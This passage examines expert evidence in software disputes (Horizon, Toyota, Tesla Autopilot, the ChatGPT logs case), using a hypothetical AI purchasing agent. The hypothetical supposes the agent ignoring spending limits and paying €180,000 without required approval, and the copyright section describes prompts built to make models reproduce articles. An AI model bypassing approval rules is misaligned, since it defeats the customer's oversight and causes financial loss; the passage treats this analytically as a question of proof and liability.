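### What the experts agreed and why the judge preferred Coyne

The experts signed four joint statements, which ran to 100 pages. By the second, they agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs causing lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Worden had said in his first report that the claimants' case rested on two or three known bugs. The experts also agreed that the version of Horizon in use by 2019 was relatively robust, partly because the Post Office had found and fixed bugs in earlier versions.

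Under cross-examination, Coyne reduced his upper figure from 29 to 13, raised it to 21 after lunch, and finally settled on 22. He explained that some of the 29 bugs on the experts' list related to other questions. Fraser accepted this explanation and found far more bugs than Worden's 12. He concluded that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the 2010 version's robustness was questionable.

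Fraser also doubted Worden's independence, mainly because of how Worden treated the evidence on remote access. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first denied this, and Worden wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses admitted that Roll was right, but Worden's second report still did not accept this. When witnesses contradict each other, an expert should explain what would follow from each account and leave the judge to choose between them.

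Worden had also relied on private explanations from a Fujitsu engineer called Jenkins, who gave no witness statement and did not appear in Worden's list of sources. An expert witness in an AI case could easily do the same by asking one of the developer's engineers how the model works. Experts will often need this help, but the other side can't check it unless the expert writes down what the engineer said.

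A Scottish judge criticised Coyne in 2018 for giving unbalanced evidence in another case. Fraser read that judgment and decided that Coyne's evidence in the Horizon trial did not have the same faults.

Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Some inserted transactions would have looked as if the subpostmaster had made them. Staff used one especially powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but nobody could say exactly what they had done. Fujitsu had no logs of such access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone signed in and out. If the integrator's logs in the purchasing dispute also recorded only sign-ins and sign-outs, they might show that an engineer had signed in the day before the payment, but not whether that engineer had changed the approval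 rule.

### Who had the error records

The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu entitled it to full and accurate records of Fujitsu's services, and even provided access for experts acting for the Post Office's opponents in a dispute. But the Post Office did not understand what records Fujitsu kept. In 2017 it told the court that the log dealt with minor issues and workarounds, which Fraser found was based on inaccurate information from Fujitsu. The Post Office's lawyers proposed as a compromise that Coyne inspect the log at Fujitsu's premises. There he found references to the support tickets, which he had not known about.

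| When | What the claimants received |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Most of the log entries they had for the trial |
| September 2018 | More than 218,000 support tickets, two weeks before the first expert reports were due |
| 31 May 2019 | More tickets, one working day before Coyne testified |
| October 2019 | Another 5,000 log entries, three months after the trial ended |

The Post Office's lawyers first said the tickets were late because Fujitsu had found a database copied more than ten years earlier. The next day, the court learned that one of the tickets was from August 2018. Another, about a bug that had left a branch £100 short, took two months to reach the claimants after a Fujitsu employee identified it during the trial. Fraser criticised the Post Office for this, but noted that the claimants had never applied for a disclosure order.

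A different set of records showed which keys someone had pressed in a branch. The Post Office often relied instead on simpler management data when it challenged subpostmasters. In 2012, that data indicated that a subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a £76.09 bill payment. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant, and the full record proved him right. Fujitsu charged the Post Office for requests above a yearly limit, which may have discouraged it from checking. Fraser thought the Post Office should have consulted the full record whenever there was a serious dispute. In the purchasing case, a dashboard showing "approved" could be just as misleading, and the expert should ask for the original log behind it.

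Fraser said that if everyone had accepted Fujitsu's description of the error log, the court would not have known the extent of the bugs. Even a capable expert like Coyne could not have identified them from the limited, short-lived reports available to subpostmasters. But access to the log was not enough. Worden had the same log and called it "a rich source of evidence", but he read only a small part of it and gave more weight to his calculation.

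This kind of inquiry is also expensive. By June 2019 the two sides had spent more than £25 million, well over the value of the shortfalls. No single subpostmaster could have paid for it, and no sensible company would spend close to that much over a missing €180,000. Customers with smaller losses would probably need to sue as a group or rely on an investigation that someone else had already paid for.

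### The presumption that a computer was working

Coyne's inspection came too late for subpostmasters whom the Post Office had already prosecuted. In England and Wales, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case once had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

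A prosecutor could therefore present a Horizon shortfall in court without first proving that Horizon was reliable. The subpostmaster had to produce some evidence of a fault, and the best evidence was in a log at Fujitsu. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that this is the usual difficulty with the presumption, since a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to find such evidence. Dillon reports more than 900 wrongful convictions in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*.

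The presumption that computers work correctly was only one reason for the wrongful convictions. Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the Post Office had a duty to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Its failure to do so was central to the Court of Appeal's decision to quash 39 convictions in 2021. The presumption made that failure easier to miss, because a court had no reason to ask about Horizon's reliability unless the defendant could point to a specific fault.

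In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on changing the rule. It worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases, including those involving fraud and sexual offences. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence*, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Horizon would be hard to classify because it recorded each sale and then calculated the shortfall.

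Members of the House of Lords tried to speed up reform through amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. The first version, in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, would have brought back section 69. A redrafted version was debated in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the opposition's spokesman saying that the need to remove the presumption was now clear, partly because of AI. Another member complained that the government's approach left the presumption in place, and asked whether it would also change the rules for civil cases. A minister had said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports. In September 2026, the ministry's page still listed the consultation only as a closed call for evidence, so the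 presumption appears to remain in force.

It is unclear what the presumption would mean for the purchasing agent. Its servers could run perfectly and its model could calculate every word as designed, and the agent could still pay €180,000 without approval. A court could therefore presume that the computer was working properly and still not know whether the agent had followed its instructions.

### When no programmer wrote the fault

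Horizon's bugs were mistakes in code or data that people had written. A Fujitsu programmer could often find the mistake, correct it and see whether reports of the problem stopped. If they did, the ticket was good evidence of what had gone wrong. But a developer that retrains a language model may cut unapproved payments from one in 500 to one in 5,000 without finding out why the model made them. The improvement shows that retraining helped, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the original payment.

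The developer's nearest equivalent to Fujitsu's log would be its test results, customer complaints and staff messages about the model's failures. These records could show that the model tended to ignore spending limits and that the developer knew, but they are less likely to show why it ignored the limit in this case.

Statistics could be more useful than they were for Horizon, because replays can measure how often the agent skips approval. But an expert could still repeat Worden's mistake. Suppose the agent skips approval for one in every 1,000 large payments. The developer's expert might say there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the model was not to blame, but that ignores how rare the other explanations are. Suppose also that the customer's staff accidentally switch off the approval rule for one large payment in 4,000, and that nothing else can go wrong. Out of 4,000 large payments, about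 four would then go unapproved because of the model and one because of the staff, so the model would be the cause in about four out of five cases.

An expert should also be careful with the developer's conclusions about why its system failed. Fraser found that Fujitsu routinely attributed problems to user error unless someone ruled it out, and sometimes closed tickets that way even when its staff had ruled it out. An AI developer's support team could similarly close a complaint about a missed approval as "unclear prompt", so the expert would need to read the prompt and the transcript before accepting that explanation.

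## The Toyota and Tesla crash trials

Fujitsu's staff recorded Horizon's faults for nearly two decades, so experts could see the same bug appear in different branches. A car crash lasts a few seconds, and the court may have only a wrecked car, a driver's memory and whatever the car's computer saved. In *Bookout v Toyota*, tried in Oklahoma in 2013, the experts had the car's source code but no electronic record of the moments before the crash. In *Benavides v Tesla*, which a federal jury in Florida decided in August 2025, the experts had a detailed record but disagreed about what it meant.

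### NASA's search for an electronic cause

Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. The throttle controls the engine's power by letting in air. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. Toyota recalled cars over loose floor mats and sticking pedals, but many plaintiffs said these did not explain every case.

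The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA to check the electronics, and NASA published the results in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011). Over about ten months, NASA's engineers investigated whether a flaw in the throttle system could cause unintended acceleration, and whether that could realistically happen in everyday driving. They had unrestricted access to the design and source code, met Toyota's engineers several times, and tested six cars the regulator had bought from owners who had complained.

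They concentrated on the 2005 Camry and searched more than 280,000 lines of code, partly with automated tools. They also exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

The team came up with two ways the electronics might open the throttle without leaving an error code. In one, two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together imitate a pressed pedal. One complainant's pedal contained a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal, that had caused a fault like the first, but the engineers found no sign of the second. In the other, software on the main processor would open the throttle while otherwise running the engine normally, and the monitoring system would not detect this. They found nothing in the code that would do this.

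NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. It also warned that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". The engineers could not observe what happened inside the engine computer during tests. They did not study faults that depend on small differences in timing, or assess how Toyota managed safety when it designed the car. They also never found a car that repeatedly sped up on its own, so they had no such car to take apart.

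These limits were easy to miss in the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, which quoted a NASA engineer as saying the team had found "no evidence" of an electronic cause. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the regulator, complained that outsiders could hardly tell how the investigators had reached their conclusions.

### What Barr found in the same software

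The car in *Bookout* was also a 2005 Camry. Jean Bookout, who was 76, left an Oklahoma freeway in 2007, sped down the exit ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Michael Barr, a software expert for the claimants, rejected this at trial, as Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) recounts.

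Barr's team read Toyota's source code in a secure room, under restrictions much like those in patent cases. His report ran to 800 pages. With the trial slides that the Center for Auto Safety (2013) published, it is possible to follow his theory step by step:

1. The engine computer ran several small programs, called tasks, that took turns on the main processor. One of them, which the trial called Task X to keep its real name secret, read the accelerator pedal and controlled the throttle and cruise control.
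2. The operating system kept a record in memory of which tasks to run. Barr found several kinds of software defect that could corrupt memory, such as a program writing past the end of its allotted space. Changing a single bit in the wrong place could stop Task X.
3. The throttle would then stay open. Lifting a foot off the accelerator would do nothing, because Task X was also the program that read the pedal.
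4. A second processor ran a safety check. If the driver pressed the brake after Task X had stopped, the check would close the throttle about a fifth of a second later. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check would work only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake.

Few drivers would think to release the brake while their car was speeding up. In one vehicle test on the slides, a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph after the task stopped, and the unintended acceleration lasted 30 seconds.

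Another expert for the claimants, Philip Koopman, testified that Toyota's software had more than 10,000 global variables, which are pieces of data that many parts of a program can change (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). With that many, it is very hard to be sure that one part of the program will not interfere with another. Barr and Koopman also said that Toyota did not have other programmers review the code and did not check the software on the second processor, which came from a supplier.

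The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013. According to Barr's statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the jury awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

### Why the two reviews differed

Barr did not think he was contradicting NASA. He said its engineers had described the right kind of malfunction but had failed to find the defects that could produce it. They may have missed those defects because they were reassured that the software kept several copies of the variables that controlled the throttle. On Barr's theory, those copies would not have helped, because the damage was to a different part of memory, the operating system's record of tasks.

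The two teams also needed different kinds of proof. NASA treated something as a finding only if vehicle tests confirmed it and evidence from real cars, such as complaints, warranty records or damaged parts, supported it. The claimants in *Bookout* only had to persuade a jury that a software fault was more likely than not. The two teams could therefore reasonably have reached different conclusions from the same code.

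Barr, unlike NASA, also worked for one side, and that is a reason to check his choice of evidence carefully. But Toyota knew its own software and could have its experts look for mistakes in his account, while readers of NASA's report could not check it in this way.

Even if Barr was right about every defect, that would establish only general causation, meaning that a fault of this kind can cause a crash of this kind. The claimants also had to prove specific causation, meaning that the fault caused this crash. The vehicle tests could not prove this because they showed what happens after Task X stops, not whether it stopped in Bookout's car.

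NASA noted that the 2005 Camry's event recorder saved no data from before a crash, so there was no electronic record of which pedal Bookout had pressed. A failed task might also leave no error code. Barr therefore had to infer the cause from the code, the tests and the other evidence about the crash. He testified that it was more likely than not the death of Task X.

That inference depends on how plausible the alternative is. Task failures may be rare, but so are crashes in which a driver presses the wrong pedal and keeps pressing it. The jury had to compare the two explanations for a crash that had already happened, and nobody had a reliable figure for how often Task X failed on the road. Another jury could have decided the other way. As the trial began, Claims Journal (2013) reported that Toyota had won both injury cases that had reached a verdict since the recalls.

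An expert in the purchasing dispute could make a similar leap. Suppose tests show that the agent sometimes skips approval when an invoice is very long. That is useful evidence of general causation, but the expert still has to check whether the €180,000 invoice was long and whether the transcript looks like the failures in the tests. If the invoice was one page, the defect is probably irrelevant to the dispute.

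### What Autopilot did before the crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot adjusted the car's speed to traffic and steered to keep it in its lane. The car was not self-driving, and McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts the parties agreed on and several they didn't. Cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo,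 was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He later accepted that it was his job to react to a stop sign, but said he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Angulo and Benavides's family sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

The claimants made three main criticisms of Tesla's design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this road, even though the owner's manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car checked whether McGee's hands were on the wheel but did not use a camera to check whether he was looking ahead. Its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. The claimants also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

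Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver who sued had been drinking. Blaming the driver was harder in this case because the plaintiffs had only been standing by the road.

### The crash data that Tesla could not find

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally gathers data from the car's sensors and software into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn it into a video showing what the car's systems detected and what they did. The claimants asked for this data in May 2023. Tesla produced camera footage and some logs but said it had never received the snapshot.

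The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's explanation. Tesla's servers index each snapshot by the ID number of the car's computer and by a trip number. Tesla said it had searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the file. At a hearing in May 2024, it told the court that it had no more data.

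The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the claimants obtained them in August 2024. At a joint inspection that October, Tesla recovered some more logs but still no snapshot. The claimants' experts then examined the data and recovered the whole snapshot file. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, drawing on the Washington Post, credits the recovery to a hacker known only by the online name greentheonly.

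The experts also found that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then accepted that the file had been on its servers all along. It called the recovery method "unconventional and untested", but this was a weak objection to the recovered file because Tesla had the same data. The objection might have carried more weight against an expert's opinion about the cause of the crash.

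The claimants accused Tesla of trying to delete the evidence and of discouraging a police investigator from asking for it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake after a reasonable search. Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that anyone had deliberately hidden data or tried to destroy it, but she found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the legal and expert costs that its failure had caused.

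The claimants recovered the snapshot largely because the car had its own copy of the data. A customer suing over a purchasing agent probably has no such copy, since the model runs on someone else's servers. If the developer says it can't find the transcript, a specialist may have no second copy to examine. Companies buying such agents should therefore have them save each transcript to a system the customer controls.

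### Different readings of the same data

The car's data showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning and did not use its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a message on the screen. The claimants also said that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or just under four seconds at 62 mph.

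The claimants took this as evidence that the car had detected the danger and done nothing. Tesla could point out that McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away and that his foot was on the accelerator. The car had also shown him a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also switched off emergency braking. Alan Moore, one of the claimants' experts, conceded that he had not conclusively said emergency braking should have activated.

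McGee's driving history could also be read in two ways. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift the car into park and back into drive, and resume using it. A jury could conclude that he was a reckless driver who ignored every warning, or that Tesla knew its warning system did not work on him.

The hardest question was what would have happened if Tesla had designed the car differently. Mary Cummings, another of the claimants' experts, blamed McGee's complacency about Autopilot, but admitted that she could not know whether he would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. Even a perfect record of the crash could not settle that, because it depends on what he would have done in a differently designed car.

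Bloom let the claims about design and warnings go to the jury. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot's defects had been a "substantial factor" in the injuries. The claimants did not have to show that Autopilot was the only or main cause.

The jury could learn from the Camry's code how a fault might happen, but not what had happened in 2007. The Tesla's data showed much of what had happened, but the parties still disagreed about what the car should have done. In the purchasing dispute, a full transcript might show that the agent had read the approval rule and then paid. The developer could still argue that a sensible integrator would have blocked the payment tool, and no log could show whether it was reasonable to expect that precaution.

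### How the jury divided the blame

The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It assessed the claimants' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

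The jury had to find that Autopilot had more likely than not contributed to the crash before it could divide responsibility between Tesla and McGee. The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of that responsibility, not the probability that Autopilot contributed. In the purchasing dispute, a tribunal could similarly divide the loss if it found that both the model's mistake and the integrator's unsafe payment tool had contributed to it.

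Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It said that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding, looking for his phone and overriding the car's safety features. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the claimants' experts had only speculated that a different design would have changed his behaviour. The experts' admissions about McGee's phone lend some support to that last point.

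Tesla also complained about how much the jury had heard about the missing data. Three witnesses testified about nothing else, even though Bloom had already found no deliberate cover-up. Bloom later ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the claimants argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. After the trial, Cummings told a reporter she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not a juror and was only guessing, but the mistake over the data may have cost Tesla far more than the legal fees.

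In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued on Tesla's side that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features. It also said that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop suddenly for no reason and cause other crashes.

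Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If it doesn't, the states want punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### Penalties for lost or withheld evidence

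US federal courts apply Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to a party that disobeys a disclosure order, and Rule 37(e) to a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept.

| What happened | What the court normally has to find | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A party disobeyed a disclosure order | The party broke the order | Make it pay costs, or bar it from using certain evidence |
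| It did so deliberately | Bad faith or wilful disobedience, harm to the other side, and no lesser penalty that would work | Decide the case against it |
| A party lost electronic evidence through carelessness | It should have kept the evidence, did not take reasonable steps, nobody can replace the evidence, and the loss harms the other side | Repair the harm, for example by letting the jury hear about the loss |
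| A party lost it on purpose | The same failures, plus an intention to deprive the other side of the evidence | Tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party |

The claimants in *Benavides* wanted Bloom to decide the whole case against Tesla, or at least to treat it as proved that Autopilot was defective. She thought the two penalties would have almost the same effect, and that both were too harsh without bad faith. The claimants had also received the data early enough before trial for their experts to use it, so the delay had done little harm to their case.

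That seems fair to a company that made a mistake, but it gives weak protection against one that is careless with inconvenient evidence. The claimants suffered little harm only because their experts had recovered the file. If the experts had failed, the court would probably have believed that the snapshot never reached Tesla, and Tesla would have faced no penalty.

Courts impose severe penalties for worse conduct. In *WeRide v Huang*, a dispute over self-driving technology, the defendant company AllRide admitted leaving automatic deletion running on its email server after the lawsuit began. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) reports that the judge ordered an investigation into what was missing, then struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against them.

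A Florida state judge was much harsher on Tesla in another case. In October 2025, he found that it had deliberately disregarded two disclosure orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test reports and related material four days before the sanctions hearing. The finding might make another judge less willing to accept that a late disclosure was an accident, but it doesn't prove that Tesla hid the snapshot in *Benavides*.

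News publishers are now making similar arguments against OpenAI, seeking sanctions in their copyright case. For a customer with a smaller dispute, the more practical problem is that the duty to keep evidence usually begins only when a party knows about a lawsuit or should expect one. A developer that routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days will probably face no penalty if it had no reason to expect a claim.

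Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes the lawyer Mike Nelson advising Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until someone has worked out what happened. In the purchasing dispute, the customer could similarly send a prompt letter asking the integrator and the developer to keep the evidence, which would make it much harder for either to say later that it had no reason to do so.

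## The news publishers' fight for ChatGPT's logs

Tesla had to find one file about one crash, whereas OpenAI holds records of tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. A federal court in New York has spent about two years deciding which of them a group of news publishers may examine.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of articles to build their AI products. The Daily News, Ziff Davis, the Intercept and others brought similar cases, and the court now handles them together. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang deals with most disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her orders if a party objects. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies.

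OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. That defence and the publishers' other claims depend partly on whether ChatGPT reproduces articles in ordinary use or only when someone sets out to make it do so. The lawyers call this reproduction "regurgitation". If it were common, readers would have less reason to pay for the original.

### Why neither side's account was enough

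The Times attached examples of copied articles to its complaint as Exhibit J. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the Times manipulated its prompts to produce "forced regurgitation". More than two years later, OpenAI was still asking Magistrate Judge Ona Wang for access to those prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

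Even with the prompts, Exhibit J could only show that ChatGPT was able to copy articles. The Times chose the examples, and they don't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI's public statement in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug" was no more useful, because "rare" could mean one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million. Real conversations are better evidence because almost nobody wrote those prompts with a lawsuit in mind.

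### Searching the training data in a locked room

The publishers also wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used for training. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently. They offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops, and Wang ordered OpenAI to set it up.

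In a later motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) described nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results that the publishers had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folders on a temporary drive the Times should not have used for storage. It says no data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches.

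On either account, experts lost work because the other side's staff ran the computers they worked on. A tribunal that orders this kind of inspection should probably also require a backup that the system's owner cannot alter. The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, as they had originally wanted.

### The order to stop deleting chats

OpenAI keeps chats in searchable form for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for storage. In January 2025, the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to keep the chats that contained their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no technology to identify them.

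On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and separately store every output log it would otherwise have deleted from then on, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the request inappropriate, and the company challenged the order. The duty to save new chats ended in September 2025. The order could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted, and it affected far more people because OpenAI could not save only the relevant chats.

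### Who may read 20 million conversations

OpenAI would have to decompress every stored chat before searching it, so the parties agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and then 120 million, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded chats from business and education accounts and from customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

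The parties then disagreed about whether the publishers could have the whole sample. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) proposed searching for runs of words from the publishers' articles and handing over the matching conversations. Software would sort the other conversations by type of use, without anyone reading them. OpenAI relied on the publishers' own estimate that between one and six conversations in 100,000 would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample.

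Everyone else's chats could include medical details, immigration problems or confidential computer code. OpenAI was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it pointed out that this does not make a conversation anonymous. In 2006, AOL released 650,000 users' searches without their names, and two Times reporters identified one woman from her searches.

The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext for withholding evidence. They argued that 14 to 24 per cent of chats were relevant because people had used them to seek information. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Wang that a question about how to poach an egg has nothing to do with the case.

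Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample in November 2025 and refused to change her mind in December. She reasoned that chats containing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims. The others were relevant to OpenAI's defence, she reasoned, because it relies partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists the three safeguards she thought were enough to protect users' privacy: the cut from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

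Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also said OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

The publishers had good reason to want the full sample of logs. If only OpenAI searched it, the publishers could not tell what the search had missed, such as an article with every tenth word changed. A neutral expert could perhaps have run both sides' searches on the full sample and released only the matches, which would have exposed fewer users' chats to the lawyers.

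Wang had earlier refused to make the Times hand over its staff's AI logs. According to Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026), the Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries for legally protected material, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. She also found those logs irrelevant to the central issue. OpenAI complained of a double standard. It had a point about privacy, since the Times could argue for its reporters in court while ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them.

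### What a sample can prove

Suppose ChatGPT reproduces part of an article in one conversation out of every 100,000. A random sample of 20 million conversations should contain about 200 such cases. The count would usually fall between about 170 and 230, so an expert could estimate the rate fairly closely. A sample of 20,000 should contain only 0.2 on average and would have an 82 per cent chance of containing none, so an expert who found none could not conclude that ChatGPT never copies articles.

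The 20 million chats are at most 0.2 per cent of the total. If the sample is random, that small share hardly matters as long as there are enough chats to include a rare event.

In the purchasing dispute, if the agent skips approval for one payment in 1,000, the customer's own 3,000 transcripts should contain about three examples. If it skips approval for one in 100,000, the customer would need transcripts from other companies, which would object to revealing their suppliers and prices. A tribunal could also use Wang's three safeguards for those transcripts. But the sample would only show how often the agent skips approval, and the customer would still have to prove why the agent skipped it when it paid the €180,000.

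### What the experts found

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein in September 2026 to decide central issues without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.00011 and 0.000002 per cent. The lowest rate would mean less than half a case in 20 million conversations, so the expert who found it must have used a different set of chats or counted something other than conversations. The longest copied passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words.

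Both sides also tried to make the models copy articles.

| Who ran the test | What they did | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 random articles and collected over 68,000 answers | No copying |
| OpenAI's expert | Used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | On average, 2.3 per cent of each article |
| Experts for three publisher groups | Used over 250 million prompts, some on models the public cannot use | Parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average under 4.4 per cent of each of those |

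If these figures are right, ordinary users very rarely received word-for-word copies, and even determined experts mostly extracted fragments. That supports OpenAI on the disputed question, although the summary comes from its own lawyers. At a rate of 24 cases in 20 million conversations, ChatGPT would still have copied from these publishers about 12,000 times in every 10 billion.

The count of 24 also leaves out close summaries, and it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT looks up an article online and uses it to write an answer, which the publishers also object to. The publishers' main figure, according to PPC Land (2026), is 10.8 million articles taken, and no sample of chats could confirm or refute that.

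The publishers' side has also had a problem with expert evidence. OpenAI says plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it. The plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026.

### What missing logs do to the answer

All these calculations assume that the sample is representative of all the chats. Suppose a representative sample of 20 million chats would contain 200 copied articles. If OpenAI loses a tenth of the chats at random, an expert will find about 180 in the remaining 18 million and calculate the same rate. But if half the people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall delete the chat afterwards, the expert will find only about 100 in a sample of 20 million. A larger sample of the surviving chats would not correct this error, but it would make the estimate look more precise.

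Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers make this argument about deleted chats. It is plausible, and it doesn't require any dishonesty by OpenAI, because users chose what to delete. But nobody can measure the effect without the deleted chats.

OpenAI also replaced some conversations that the publishers had selected. According to the News Plaintiffs, it had deleted more than a million of them by the time it produced the sample, and it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these made up about 9 per cent of the sample. If the replaced conversations had been ten times as likely as the others to contain a copied article, the original sample would have contained about 43 cases instead of 24, which is still around two in a million. The replacements alone therefore seem unlikely to overturn OpenAI's result on word-for-word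 copying. The publishers' expert thinks they did more damage to the evidence about online look-ups.

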